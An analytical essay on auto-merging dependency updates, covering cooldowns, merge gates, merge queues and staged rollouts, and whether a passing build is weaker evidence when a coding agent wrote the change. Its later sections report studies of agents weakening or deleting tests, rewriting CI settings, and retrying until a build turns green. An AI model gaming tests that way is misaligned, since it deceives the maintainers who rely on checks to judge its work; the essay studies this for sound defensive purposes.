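A wait of a few days is short compared with the time that vulnerabilities usually remain undisclosed. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm version and the vulnerability's appearance in a public database. But those few days may be riskier than the months before them, because once a maintainer publishes a fix, an attacker can read the changed code and work out what was wrong with the old version.

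Two studies of attacks on software vulnerabilities suggest that delaying updates increases the risk of a successful attack. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) used data from 2008 to 2020 to estimate how often well-resourced hacking groups would have succeeded against different update policies, and found that updating immediately gave the lowest risk. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) found that organisations that installed every update a month late faced about the same risk as those that waited for an announced vulnerability and then took a month to respond. These results are stronger evidence against long cooldowns than against Dependabot's three-day default, which is about a tenth as long as the delays studied.

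### Attacks that outlast the wait

GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor. The xz backdoor would have outlasted every delay described here, including Snyk's. Some malicious packages last far longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites one on PyPI, the Python registry, that stole cloud passwords and stayed available from March 2021 to November 2024.

Attackers could also adapt. insanitybit argues that the record of quick discoveries comes from a period when attackers expected their targets to update quickly. If most projects start waiting three days, an attacker can write code that does nothing for the first four. Past attacks can't rule this out, and it is the best reason to doubt that a seven-day cooldown would keep blocking eight in ten attacks. But an attacker who waits also risks detection, because the malicious code has to sit in a public registry for those four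 days, where scanners can examine it and the account's real owner may notice a release they didn't publish.

A related criticism is that the age of a release doesn't show whether anybody has inspected it. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes this point while promoting the company's own product for screening releases, but the point is correct. Three days without a reported problem are much stronger evidence of safety for axios, which many people and scanners watch, than for a package with a few hundred users. The password-stealing package on PyPI had 37,100 total downloads, fewer than a thousand a month. The evidence for cooldowns comes mainly from well-known packages and may not apply equally to obscure ones.

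A bot cannot always check a release's age reliably. Projects often refer to GitHub Actions components by a version tag, a label that the component's maintainers can move to different code. The attack on a component called tj-actions moved an existing tag to a new commit, so projects that relied on the tag could receive the malicious code without any update for a bot to delay. Dependabot also measures the age of these components from the date of the tagged commit. A 100-day-old commit released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown immediately, as Nesbitt points out.

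### Does waiting catch ordinary bugs?

Early users notice some bugs quickly, and projects using Greenkeeper that reversed an upgrade typically did so within days. A project that waited a week could have avoided some of those upgrades, as long as other projects hadn't waited too.

But when maintainers fix an ordinary bug, they usually publish a new version and leave the faulty one available. Suppose a library releases a faulty version 2.3.0 at noon on Monday and a corrected 2.3.1 at noon on Tuesday. Under a three-day cooldown, 2.3.0 becomes eligible at noon on Thursday and 2.3.1 at noon on Friday. A bot that runs on Thursday evening and checks only the age of each release will therefore propose the faulty version. The cooldown delays the bug, but the project still has it for a day. This problem rarely arises with malware, because the registry removes the malicious version.

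According to Nesbitt, developers of pub, the package manager for the Dart language, have discussed a remedy. It would skip a release if another soon followed, since the second probably fixed something.

Many bugs also take longer than a few days to appear. One participant in an online discussion with swatcoder called the idea that extra time catches more bugs "a bedtime story", because people mostly notice bugs after deployment. If every project delays deployment equally, people notice the bugs later. Woodruff's reply about security companies doesn't apply to these bugs, because those companies look for malicious code and have no reason to check whether a library calculates public holidays correctly.

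Dependabot's default three-day wait may even slow the discovery of ordinary bugs, because the CI runs that feed its compatibility score now mostly start at least three days after a release. When the wait ends, the score may have no more data than it did on release day. Renovate's adoption figures can still grow during the wait, but only if enough of its users choose not to wait.

Tanaka and colleagues studied who uses cooldowns, not whether cooldowns prevent bad merges. To measure the effect on ordinary bugs, researchers would need to compare how often teams revert similar updates merged on the first, third and seventh days after release. Even if waiting greatly reduced those reverts, it would not prevent faults that depend on one project's set-up. For example, the new version of strscan would have stopped Open Build Service's server from starting no matter how long the team had waited to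 install it.

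## What conditions do maintainers set before a bot may merge?

Teams that auto-merge usually require more than a green build. They also limit which updates can merge, so that people still review the ones most likely to cause trouble. Together these conditions form a merge gate. Each of the common ones leaves a gap:

| Condition | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only patch and minor versions | releases that announce breaking changes | breaking changes under a harmless version number |
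| Only development tools | faults that would reach users | malicious code that runs on developers' and test machines |
| Only packages on an allow-list | releases from publishers the team hasn't vetted | transitive dependencies that arrive with a listed package |
| Required checks must pass | updates that break the build or the tests | faults that the checks don't test for |
| The head commit hasn't changed since the tests | untested changes added to the branch later | changes to the main branch since the tests |
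| Only the manifest and lockfile change | edits to the project's code or tests | anything inside the new release |

The head commit is the latest commit on the pull request's branch. If someone adds a commit after the tests pass, the test result no longer covers the code that would merge. Gates usually also check that the bot wrote the change, although a check that relies on the bot's displayed name can be spoofed.

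The right conditions depend on how good a project's tests are. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* offers two levels. "Gentle" covers patch releases, lockfile maintenance and other small changes, and "moderate" adds minor releases. Developers should choose based on their confidence in their CI, because the exact update types at each level may change. In the guidebook's example of a project that opts out, the team records three reasons: manual deployment, no staging environment and very few tests.

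The University of Cambridge uses a second bot to approve Renovate's changes. This bot works only during working hours on weekdays, so that somebody is likely to be around to revert a bad update. GitLab withdraws the approval if anyone pushes further changes, according to the university's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests*.

A single project may also need different rules for different parts of its code. Developers of Sirius, a system at Britain's Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), proposed splitting updates by directory or language, so that updates to well-tested parts could merge automatically while the rest waited for a person. OPG's *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023) also ruled out lockfile maintenance, which Renovate's maintainers think is probably the safest kind of update to auto-merge. The Sirius developers wanted every release to be at least three days old, and lockfile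 maintenance could bring in newer ones.

A year later, OPG's *ADR-011 Patching Expectations* (2024) recommended against auto-merge altogether. OPG expects developers to follow their changes through to production, but nobody is responsible for a change that merges by itself, perhaps on a bank holiday. Restricting automatic merges to working hours would prevent merges on bank holidays but still leave nobody responsible for the changes. A team could solve that by making one person responsible for each day's automatic merges.

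### GOV.UK's merge service

The developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, have published their reasons for each version of their conditions for automatic merging. In an early 2023 survey, a quarter of the developers who responded said they struggled with the number of Dependabot pull requests. One of GOV.UK's own packages had accounted for 576 of these pull requests between October 2022 and January 2023, which would have taken almost ten hours to check at a minute each.

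*Allow auto-merging of 'internal' Dependabot PRs* proposed a service that would merge an update only under five conditions. GOV.UK developers had to maintain the dependency, the update had to be a patch or minor release, and CI had to pass. The merge had to happen during office hours, and the application had to deploy automatically after every merge.

The developers gave two reasons for requiring automatic deployment. First, applications with automatic deployment were supposed to have tests covering more than 95% of their code, although nothing enforced that figure. Second, faults would show up soon after the merge. If someone has to trigger each deployment, a bad update may go unnoticed for weeks and then reach users along with many other changes. The 95% figure offers limited reassurance because it counts only the application's own code, and Hejderup and Gousios found that tests often miss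 much of the code in dependencies.

The proposal rejected a rule against updates that also changed transitive dependencies, because someone at GOV.UK should already have assessed an outside package before an internal package adopted it. The rule would also have blocked many of the updates the service was meant to handle.

The developers changed their minds when they saw what Dependabot's pull requests contained. *ADR 2* (2023), one of the project's architecture decision records, describes an update to an internal package from version 35.3.2 to 35.3.5. When someone ran the same update by hand, Ruby's package manager, Bundler, also updated four outside packages. The developers worried that the maintainer of an outside package could wait for GOV.UK to publish an internal release, then immediately publish a malicious version of their own package. Dependabot might put both updates in one pull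 request, and the service would approve it. The developers therefore refused updates that changed any other dependency.

In the first three months, the service merged one pull request. Bundler has an option that updates a package without changing others, but Dependabot had no equivalent setting. In November 2023 the developers dropped the restriction, and the number of automatic merges rose immediately. *ADR 4* (2023) calls the resulting opening for attackers "small but acceptable".

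From then on, the "internal only" condition applied only to the package that Dependabot set out to update, and that update could bring in outside code. The service went on to merge almost 200 pull requests without incident, nearly all of which updated at least one outside package. This suggests that ordinary breakages are uncommon, although 200 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%. They provide very little evidence about attacks, which are rare and may never have targeted these packages during that time.

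GOV.UK's next policy, RFC 167, allowed teams to auto-merge external dependencies as well. Its main argument was that manual review gave a false sense of security. More than 90% of the developers surveyed did not fully follow the organisation's review instructions, and over half didn't know they existed. Even a conscientious reviewer may lack the expertise to spot dangerous code among hundreds of changed lines, and an attacker can describe a malicious release as a harmless bug fix. A maintainer can also alter a package on their own computer before publishing it to the registry, and a reviewer who read every line on GitHub would not see the change.

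This is a convincing case that the reviews were adding little, but a weaker one for what should replace them. The policy requires a scan for known vulnerabilities, which can't catch a malicious release too new to be on any list. RFC 167 acknowledges that tools for scanning source code weren't ready to find dangerous code in dependencies either. GOV.UK's manual now also suggests a cooldown, which deals with new malicious releases more directly.

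Teams have to opt in to *govuk-dependabot-merger*, which lets them set different rules for each package. Its sample configuration limits automatic merges of Rails, the web framework, to patch releases because larger upgrades need manual work even when the tests pass.

The merge service also created a new target for attackers, because it holds an access token that can approve and merge changes. According to *ADR 3* (2023), the token works in all of the organisation's repositories. *ADR 1* (2023) explains that a developer who could edit the service's code might extract the token and use it to put malicious code into live applications, so the team limited who had access.

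A strict gate can also obstruct updates it would have allowed, because the updates it holds back count towards Dependabot's limit on open pull requests. *Manage dependencies with Dependabot* says a low limit has contributed to incidents in which security updates were blocked, and recommends a limit of at least ten.

### Seven conditions at playpark

The Japanese software company playpark designed a much more detailed gate for one of its own products. Dependabot's security updates go to the product's main branch, and every merge there starts a deployment to production. playpark's *脆弱性の修正PRを自動でmainに入れた初週* (2026), whose title refers to the first week of merging vulnerability fixes automatically, lists seven conditions:

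1. CI ran on the pull request and succeeded.
2. All four CI jobs succeeded, including the tests and the build. Skipped and cancelled jobs don't count.
3. The head commit is the one that CI tested.
4. Dependabot wrote every commit, and each has a verified signature.
5. The only changes are to the lockfile and to the dependency versions in package.json.
6. Every package that the lockfile updates moves by a patch or minor version.
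7. Every new version has been public for at least 24 hours.

The fifth condition matters because package.json can also contain the commands that CI runs, so a pull request that rewrote those commands could pass without running the tests. The last condition doesn't depend on CI, because a malicious package can run its own code during the tests and fake a pass.

Dependabot opened four security updates almost at once, for the packages ip-address, source-map-js, vite and zod. The gate ran twice on each pull request and correctly blocked the merge all eight times, because the CI runs had been cancelled. Dependabot adds two labels to each new pull request, and each label restarted playpark's CI, cancelling the previous run.

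The updates to ip-address and source-map-js merged automatically once CI had finished properly. The gate held back the vite update, although its build was green and a gate that checked only the title would have merged it as a patch update, from 8.3.0 to 8.3.8. The lockfile showed that the update would also bring in a new major version of one transitive dependency and beta releases of two others.

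The zod update failed a different condition. A few minutes after the first two merges, Dependabot rebuilt its branch, so the head commit no longer matched the one CI had tested. CI passed on the new commit, but the gate still could not find an updated package in the lockfile. It looked for added versions, and the pull request only removed the old version of zod. The new one was already there because another dependency used it. playpark had programmed the gate to stop whenever it couldn't read an update, so this oversight did no damage, but someone had to merge the update manually.

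Merging the vite pull request broke the main branch. Someone merged it by hand a little over ten minutes after the source-map-js pull request had merged, without first bringing the vite branch up to date. Both pull requests had added the same source-map-js entry to the lockfile. Git combined the two files as text and kept both copies, and the package manager rejected the lockfile because of the duplicate. The main branch stayed broken for more than an hour and a half. Production kept running the previous version because the new deployment failed.

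A person overruled the gate and broke the main branch, but playpark points out that the gate would have broken it in the same way if vite had met the sixth condition. The gate had assessed vite after source-map-js merged, and vite's head commit hadn't changed. None of the seven conditions checked whether the main branch had changed since CI ran.

### How two green changes can break the main branch

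Two changes can also fail together without touching the same file. Suppose the online shop uses version 2.4 of its delivery-date library, and Dependabot proposes version 2.5, which no longer accepts dates written as text. The build passes because nothing in the shop sends the library dates in that form. Meanwhile, a developer adds a page for gift orders that does. That build also passes because it still uses version 2.4, but the page will break once both changes are merged.

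| What CI tests | Library version | Gift page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library update alone | 2.5 | absent | green |
| The gift page alone | 2.4 | present | green |
| Both changes | 2.5 | present | red |

Git reports no conflict, because one change edits the manifest and lockfile while the other adds a page. If both are merged because each passed its own build, the main branch ends up with a combination of changes that nobody has tested.

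A merge queue tests the combination of the library update and the gift page before it reaches the main branch. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, each pull request must first pass its own checks. If the library update enters the queue first, GitHub creates a temporary branch that adds it to the current main branch, and CI tests that branch. When the gift page enters, GitHub creates a second temporary branch that also includes the gift page. That build fails, so GitHub removes the gift page from the queue and merges only the library update. The developer can then change how the page passes its dates and try again.

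Which change has to wait depends on the order in which they enter. If the gift page had entered first, GitHub would have merged it and removed the library update. Someone investigating the failed build might then have blamed the new release without noticing that the gift page had been added in the meantime.

In this example, CI runs twice before the changes enter the queue and twice inside it. Testing the corrected gift page on its own and again in the queue brings the total to six runs. Without the queue, CI would have run only twice, but the main branch would be broken.

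GitHub's older alternative is to require every branch to be up to date with the main branch before merging. That gives the same protection, but changes have to merge one at a time. If ten pull requests have passed CI and each run takes 20 minutes, retesting the last nine in turn takes three hours. A queue can test all ten combinations at once and finish in about 20 minutes if enough test machines are free, using ten CI runs instead of nine.

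If the first of the ten changes in the queue fails, GitHub removes it and rebuilds the temporary branches for the nine behind it. Moving an urgent fix to the front also forces a rebuild of everything in progress. Flaky tests can cause rebuilds even when every change works. With the 10% false alarm rate used earlier, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten working changes fails.

GitHub has a setting that reduces this problem by letting a group of changes merge as long as the last one passes its checks, since that build includes all the others. The main branch then works with the whole group, but an individual change may not work without the ones after it, which could complicate a later revert.

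GitHub offers merge queues only to organisations, which need the Enterprise Cloud plan to use them on private repositories (*Merging a pull request with a merge queue*). playpark has identified a cheaper fix, in which its program would check that the pull request's branch already contains the latest commit on the main branch. When it published its account, playpark had not yet adopted this check or either of GitHub's features.

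A merge queue can also introduce faults. On 23 April 2026, a bug in GitHub's queue caused some merges to undo changes that had merged earlier. The bug affected groups of two or more pull requests that used squash merging, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. No commits were lost, but the main branches contained the wrong code, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) shows that the faulty merges began at 16:05 UTC and the company posted its first notice at 19:50.

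Retesting the main branch after each merge would catch only some faults of this kind. If a bad merge removes a feature together with its tests, the remaining tests can still pass. It would be safer to compare the files on the main branch with the files that CI tested in the queue.

### Limiting the damage after a merge

Since no gate catches every problem, some teams also release merged changes gradually. In a staged rollout, the new version first handles a small share of the traffic while the old version handles the rest. Developers call this first stage a canary. If monitoring shows that the new version produces more errors or responds more slowly than the old one, the deployment system can go back to the old version automatically.

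A canary would probably have exposed the faults at Open Build Service and Buildkite, where the new version could not start. It also limits the harm from common errors. If a service handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version for the first hour, an update that breaks one request in 100 causes about 100 failures in that hour instead of 10,000. But an update that breaks only one request in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of causing no failures during the canary, so the fault would go unnoticed.

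Reverting to the old version can't undo the theft of passwords that a malicious release has already copied, so these controls are a stronger reason to relax a gate that guards against accidental faults than one that guards against attacks.

Netflix relies heavily on such controls and aims to update quickly. *From Lag to Lightning* (Perez Alcolea and Chipman, 2025) describes deploying dependency updates across thousands of repositories within hours, without human involvement. By comparison, GOV.UK's service runs once a day.

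Bleifer's *Confidently Automating Changes Across a Diverse Fleet* describes Netflix's system for automated changes. The system first opens a draft pull request and waits for its checks to pass. It can then run a canary before the merge. If the canary passes, the system checks the repository's permissions and the service's confidence rating. This rating reflects the quality of the service's tests and monitoring, and whether its team is comfortable with automatic changes. Changes to highly rated services merge automatically, and changes to the others need a person. The system then checks the build on the main branch and follows the deployment. Less critical services go first, and engineers can stop the whole campaign at any point.

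To find out where this process got stuck, Bleifer's team sent a harmless change to the services' logging through it. The results show how far much of Netflix still was from updating within hours:

| | First exercise | Latest exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 120 | more than 2,000 |
| Time to finish | 86 days | 26 days |
| Services that needed a person to step in | 44% | 21% |

Both accounts can be true, because an exercise ends only when the slowest service finishes, and many of the others may have finished within hours. The share of services that needed manual work fell from 44% of 120 to 21% of 2,000, but the number rose from about 53 to 420. Netflix aims to finish any change within a week, or within two days for a critical vulnerability.

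The delays came mostly from people and processes around the code. Pull requests stayed open for weeks because the system had no correct contact for the team that owned the service. Many services also required someone to approve each deployment. Bleifer's team and its colleagues removed those approvals where a service had good tests or where past records showed that the approval wasn't preventing problems. This cut manual interventions for deployment approvals by 77%. Other teams could similarly review their own conditions by counting how often each one has held back a faulty update. However, a condition that guards against rare attacks may be worth keeping even if it has never stopped one.

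Bleifer doesn't say how many automated changes later caused problems, so we can't tell from the exercises whether Netflix's approach is safer than a slower gate. Netflix engineers had already learned from an earlier Java upgrade campaign that their existing checks might not be enough. When an audience member asked about small errors that pass both tests and canaries, Bleifer replied that Netflix has to rely at some point on each team's own monitoring. The engineers running a campaign can add measurements suited to their change. For the shop's delivery-date library, that might mean tracking how many orders arrive later than promised, because a page that shows the wrong date still loads quickly and reports no error.

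## Is a green build weaker evidence when a language model wrote the change?

A green build is usually weaker evidence when a language model wrote the change, because a coding agent can keep changing its work until the build passes and can edit the tests that the build runs. An update bot does neither. Dependabot, for example, proposes the same new version whether or not the tests will pass, so a green build can't result from the bot adjusting its change to suit the tests.

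| | Update bot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files it changes | normally only the manifest and lockfile | any file, including tests and CI settings |
| Predictability | a program can check that only versions changed | depends on the task and on how the model approaches it |
| After a red build | leaves the pull request for a person | reads the errors, edits its work and tries again |
| Given the same job twice | makes the same edit, unless a newer version has appeared | may write different code |

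An agent's change isn't necessarily large. Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied those from popular repositories. The median pull request changed 52 lines for people, between 61 and 96 for four of the agents, and 495 for the fifth, Claude Code. A bot can change more lines than that in a lockfile, but a program can confirm that they only record new versions, as playpark's gate did, whereas no simple rule can confirm that 60 lines of new code do what they should.

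Agents also tend to combine more tasks in one pull request than developers do. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pull requests written with Claude Code to others by the same developers. Among the merged pull requests they labelled by hand, 39.9% of the agent's had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of the developers' own. The most common combination was a new feature and its tests. Submitting them together is good practice, but it means that the same author wrote both the code and its tests.

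Some changes affect the checks more directly. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined merged pull requests that agents opened in June and July 2025. About 4.5% changed both the application and the files that control how it is tested, packaged or deployed. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of these pull requests were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification, because a change that rewrites the CI settings helps determine whether it passes. The term fits only some of these pull requests, since a new deployment script may not affect the tests.

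Dependabot can give an update a compatibility score because thousands of projects receive the same edit. An agent's code has no such score, because no other project has tried it. An agent's past record is also a less reliable guide, since its results depend on both the model and the program that runs it. When Luo and colleagues tested the model GPT-5.5 on 203 upgrades, it completed 70 with one program and 100 with another.

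### Trying again after a red build

Suppose the online shop's gift page is already on the main branch when Dependabot proposes the delivery-date library version that rejects dates written as text. The build fails and stays red until a person acts. Rerunning it on the same change won't help unless a flaky test caused the failure.

An agent with the same job reads the error and adds code that converts the text to a date. The shop's customers type 03/04 for 3 April, but the agent's code reads it as 4 March. If the only test uses a gift order for 5 May, the build turns green, because 05/05 means the same in either order.

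How often this happens depends on two chances. Call c the chance that an attempt is right, and m the chance that a wrong attempt passes the tests. Take c = 50% and m = 20%, which are only illustrative. Out of 100 first attempts, 50 are right and pass, 10 are wrong and pass, and 40 are wrong and fail. With an update bot, the process would stop there and people would have 40 red builds to look at. The agent tries those 40 again and gets 20 right and 4 wrong but green, with 16 still red. If it continues until every build is green, it ends with 83.3 right changes and 16.7 wrong ones:

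```
P(wrong | green) = (1 − c)m / [ c + (1 − c)m ] = 0.1 / 0.6 = 16.7%
```

This is the earlier formula for broken updates, with b = 1 − c, d = 1 − m and no false alarms.

Retrying therefore raises the number of wrong changes that pass from 10 to 16.7 out of 100. Under these assumptions, a green build is no less trustworthy after retries, because 10 of the 60 first attempts that passed were wrong, which is also 16.7%. Retrying is harmful because people would have examined the red builds but may not examine the green ones that replace them.

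If c = 0, every change that gets a green build is wrong. This could happen when a task depends on something the agent cannot know, such as the order in which the shop's customers write dates. With m = 20%, the agent would still get a green build after five attempts on average.

The calculation assumes that every task is equally difficult, that attempts are independent, that a right attempt always passes and that the tests stay the same. None of these is quite true, and the first matters most. Suppose instead that half the tasks are so easy that the agent always gets them right, and the other half are impossible for it. The average c is still 50%, and the first attempts produce the same totals as before. But now only impossible tasks are left to retry:

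| Attempts allowed | Equal tasks: wrong but green, out of 100 | Equal tasks: share of green builds that are wrong | Mixed tasks: wrong but green, out of 100 | Mixed tasks: share of green builds that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.7% | 10 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.7% | 24.4 | 32.8% |
| 10 | 16.7 | 16.7% | 44.6 | 47.2% |
| No limit | 16.7 | 16.7% | 50 | 50% |

When tasks vary in difficulty, a green build on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than one on the first. Some evidence for this comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which tracked agents' merged pull requests to see which later needed a fix. Within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing one. Commits aren't the same as attempts, but a team that auto-merges agents' changes has good reason to record how many attempts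 each change took.

Attempts aren't independent either, because the agent reads the error messages. These may help it find the real fault, or they may only show it what the tests check. In the original example, 40 builds were red after the first attempt. If feedback raises c to 80% on the second attempt, 12.4% of the green builds from both attempts are wrong. If c stays at 50% but m rises to 60%, because the agent has learned what will pass, 23.9% are wrong. I know of no way to distinguish these cases by the colour of the build.

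A correct attempt can also fail the tests. OpenAI notes that in coding benchmarks, tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. If 10% of correct attempts fail, the share of green builds that are wrong rises from 16.7% to 18.2%, and the agent sometimes abandons a correct solution for a wrong one that passes. Finally, an agent may change the tests, and if it deletes the one that failed, m for its next attempt may be close to 100%.

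### Upgrades that need code changes

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called DepBench to find out whether agents can finish upgrades that a bot can't. They began with 4,660 merged pull requests in which a bot had proposed a new version and a person had then changed the code or tests. They ended up with 203 tasks from JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python projects, and split each one into the version change, the developer's repair and the new tests. A task qualified only if the build gave the required result in four states:

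| State of the project | Required result |
|---|---|
| Original project | pass |
| New version and new tests, without the repair | fail |
| New version, new tests and the repair | pass |
| New tests and the repair, with the old version | fail |

The second check shows that the upgrade requires a repair, so an update bot working alone would fail all 203 tasks. The fourth check excludes tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading anything.

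Each agent received the original project, an instruction to upgrade the dependency and an hour to do it. It could run commands and tests, but it never saw the developer's repair or the new tests, which decided the result. Luo and colleagues ran three models in up to four programs, once per task:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 99 | 100 | 81 |
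| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | not tested | 88 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | not tested | 57 | 53 |

The best combination solved 100 of the 203 tasks, or 49.3%, and 65 tasks were not solved by any of the ten. All three models are older than the strongest ones on sale in December 2026, which would probably do better. The tasks are also much harder than ordinary updates, because the benchmark leaves out every update that a bot could have completed.

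The results suggest that upgrades vary widely in difficulty. The four programs running GPT-5.5 succeeded 43% of the time on average. If every task had been equally hard, all four would have failed about 21 tasks and all four would have solved about 7. The actual numbers were 77 and 46. This is closer to the mix of easy and impossible tasks, in which retrying most weakens a green build as evidence.

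Luo and colleagues also classified the 1,262 failed runs, some of which received several labels:

| What went wrong | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behaviour after the upgrade | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the problem | 361 | 28.6% |
| Installation or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
| Out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No upgrade attempted | 154 | 12.2% |
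| Failure of the program or its surroundings | 74 | 5.9% |
| Test tampering | 71 | 5.6% |

Two language models assigned these labels separately for each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Two cases illustrate the most common labels. In one, a GitLab library switched to a larger integer type for its identifiers. Two agents updated part of the project but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type. In the other, a database project upgraded the Gremlin query engine. The new version reports an error when a sum exceeds the largest number it can store, but both agents added code to preserve the old behaviour.

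The Gremlin failure is more worrying for anyone relying on a green build. The project's existing test was written for the old behaviour, so code that kept that behaviour could pass, but a correct upgrade had to change the test. The developers' new tests corrected existing expectations in 142 of the 203 tasks, so this isn't unusual. An agent can therefore get an upgrade wrong without editing any tests, by fitting the code to an outdated one.

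### Changes that pass tests but aren't ready to merge

The hidden tests in DepBench check behaviour that a project's own tests may miss, but code can pass tests like these and still be unfit to merge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this in a small study (*Research Update*, 2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

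Four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these still got the main function wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that each would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, though this was a rough judgement by people who didn't maintain the projects.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with maintainers. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that had already been merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Across all the tasks, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate.

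These results don't give a value for m, because some of the rejected code worked correctly but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A bot's version change has no style for a reviewer to criticise. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may well do better. Still, a project that merges every green build skips the review in which the maintainers raised these objections.

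### How often do agents weaken tests?

On the available figures, agents don't often tamper with tests. The 71 cases in DepBench amount to 3.5% of its 2,030 runs. Among failed runs, the rate ranged from 3.0% to 9.6% depending on the model and program. The label covers only tests that an agent decisively weakened or bypassed, and Luo and colleagues didn't apply it to successful runs.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found even less tampering. Four coding agents worked through 504 steps that called for new tests, and they edited test files in 445 of them. They never marked a test to be skipped, and their versions of the tests never passed when the originals failed. With no cases in 504 steps, the true rate for similar work is probably below 0.6%. DepBench's tasks were so hard that most of the agents failed them, which may be why tampering was more common there.

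Even a low rate of weakened tests matters if changes merge automatically. If 1% of agents' changes weakened a test, a team that merged 300 agent changes would have three weakened tests, and each would make later builds less reliable too. The same number of ordinary Dependabot updates would not change the tests.

In everyday projects, agents add more tests than they remove. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Pull requests written with an agent's help had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests that human pull requests of the same size had, and they were less likely to change or delete existing tests. When they did change tests, they were more likely to add assertions, the lines that check a result. Test coverage of the changed code was about the same in both groups.

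More tests don't always mean better tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other authors' commits. A mock stands in for real code, such as a payment library, so a test that uses one won't detect changes in the code it replaces.

Agents also often change code that a project's existing tests never run. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests and found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents had changed in Java but 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so a green build from those tests alone would be very weak evidence that the change works. Agents changed tests in about half of the pull requests that changed code, so many of the others had only the existing tests.

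### What happens after agents' changes merge

If green builds for agents' changes were badly misleading, one would expect teams to reverse many of those changes later. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had merged, with large differences between products. Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and counted reverts:

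| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| People | 76.4% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, in opposite directions. The revert rates are rough, because Kraishan took the file each pull request had changed most and looked for later commits to it whose messages mentioned a revert. This could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, and would miss a revert whose message didn't mention it.

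Merge rates are even harder to interpret. *AIDev* covers everything from spelling corrections to new features, and people choose which jobs to give an agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual review of 717 pull requests and concludes that the outcome alone is a poor measure of an agent's ability, because it also depends on how each project works. The comparison by Watanabe and colleagues at least used the same developers for both groups, and 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code were merged, against 91.0% of the others. Just over half of the merged pull requests in each group needed no revision.

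Later fixes give a less favourable picture of agents' work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. Codex had the highest fix rate of the five agents, although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study. Teams using Codex may find it easier to request another change than to undo the first, which could explain the difference. Of the fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the agent that wrote the original change.

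*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

These studies suggest that agents' merged changes in 2025 were about as reliable as people's, or slightly less so. They don't show how reliable an agent's green build is without human involvement, because people selected the tasks and approved many of the changes. They also count only the faults that somebody noticed, and a wrong date on the gift page might go unreported for months.

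### The versions agents choose

An update bot looks up the available versions in the registry. An agent may instead write a version number from its training data, which can be years old. The tests are unlikely to fail, because an outdated or vulnerable version often still works.

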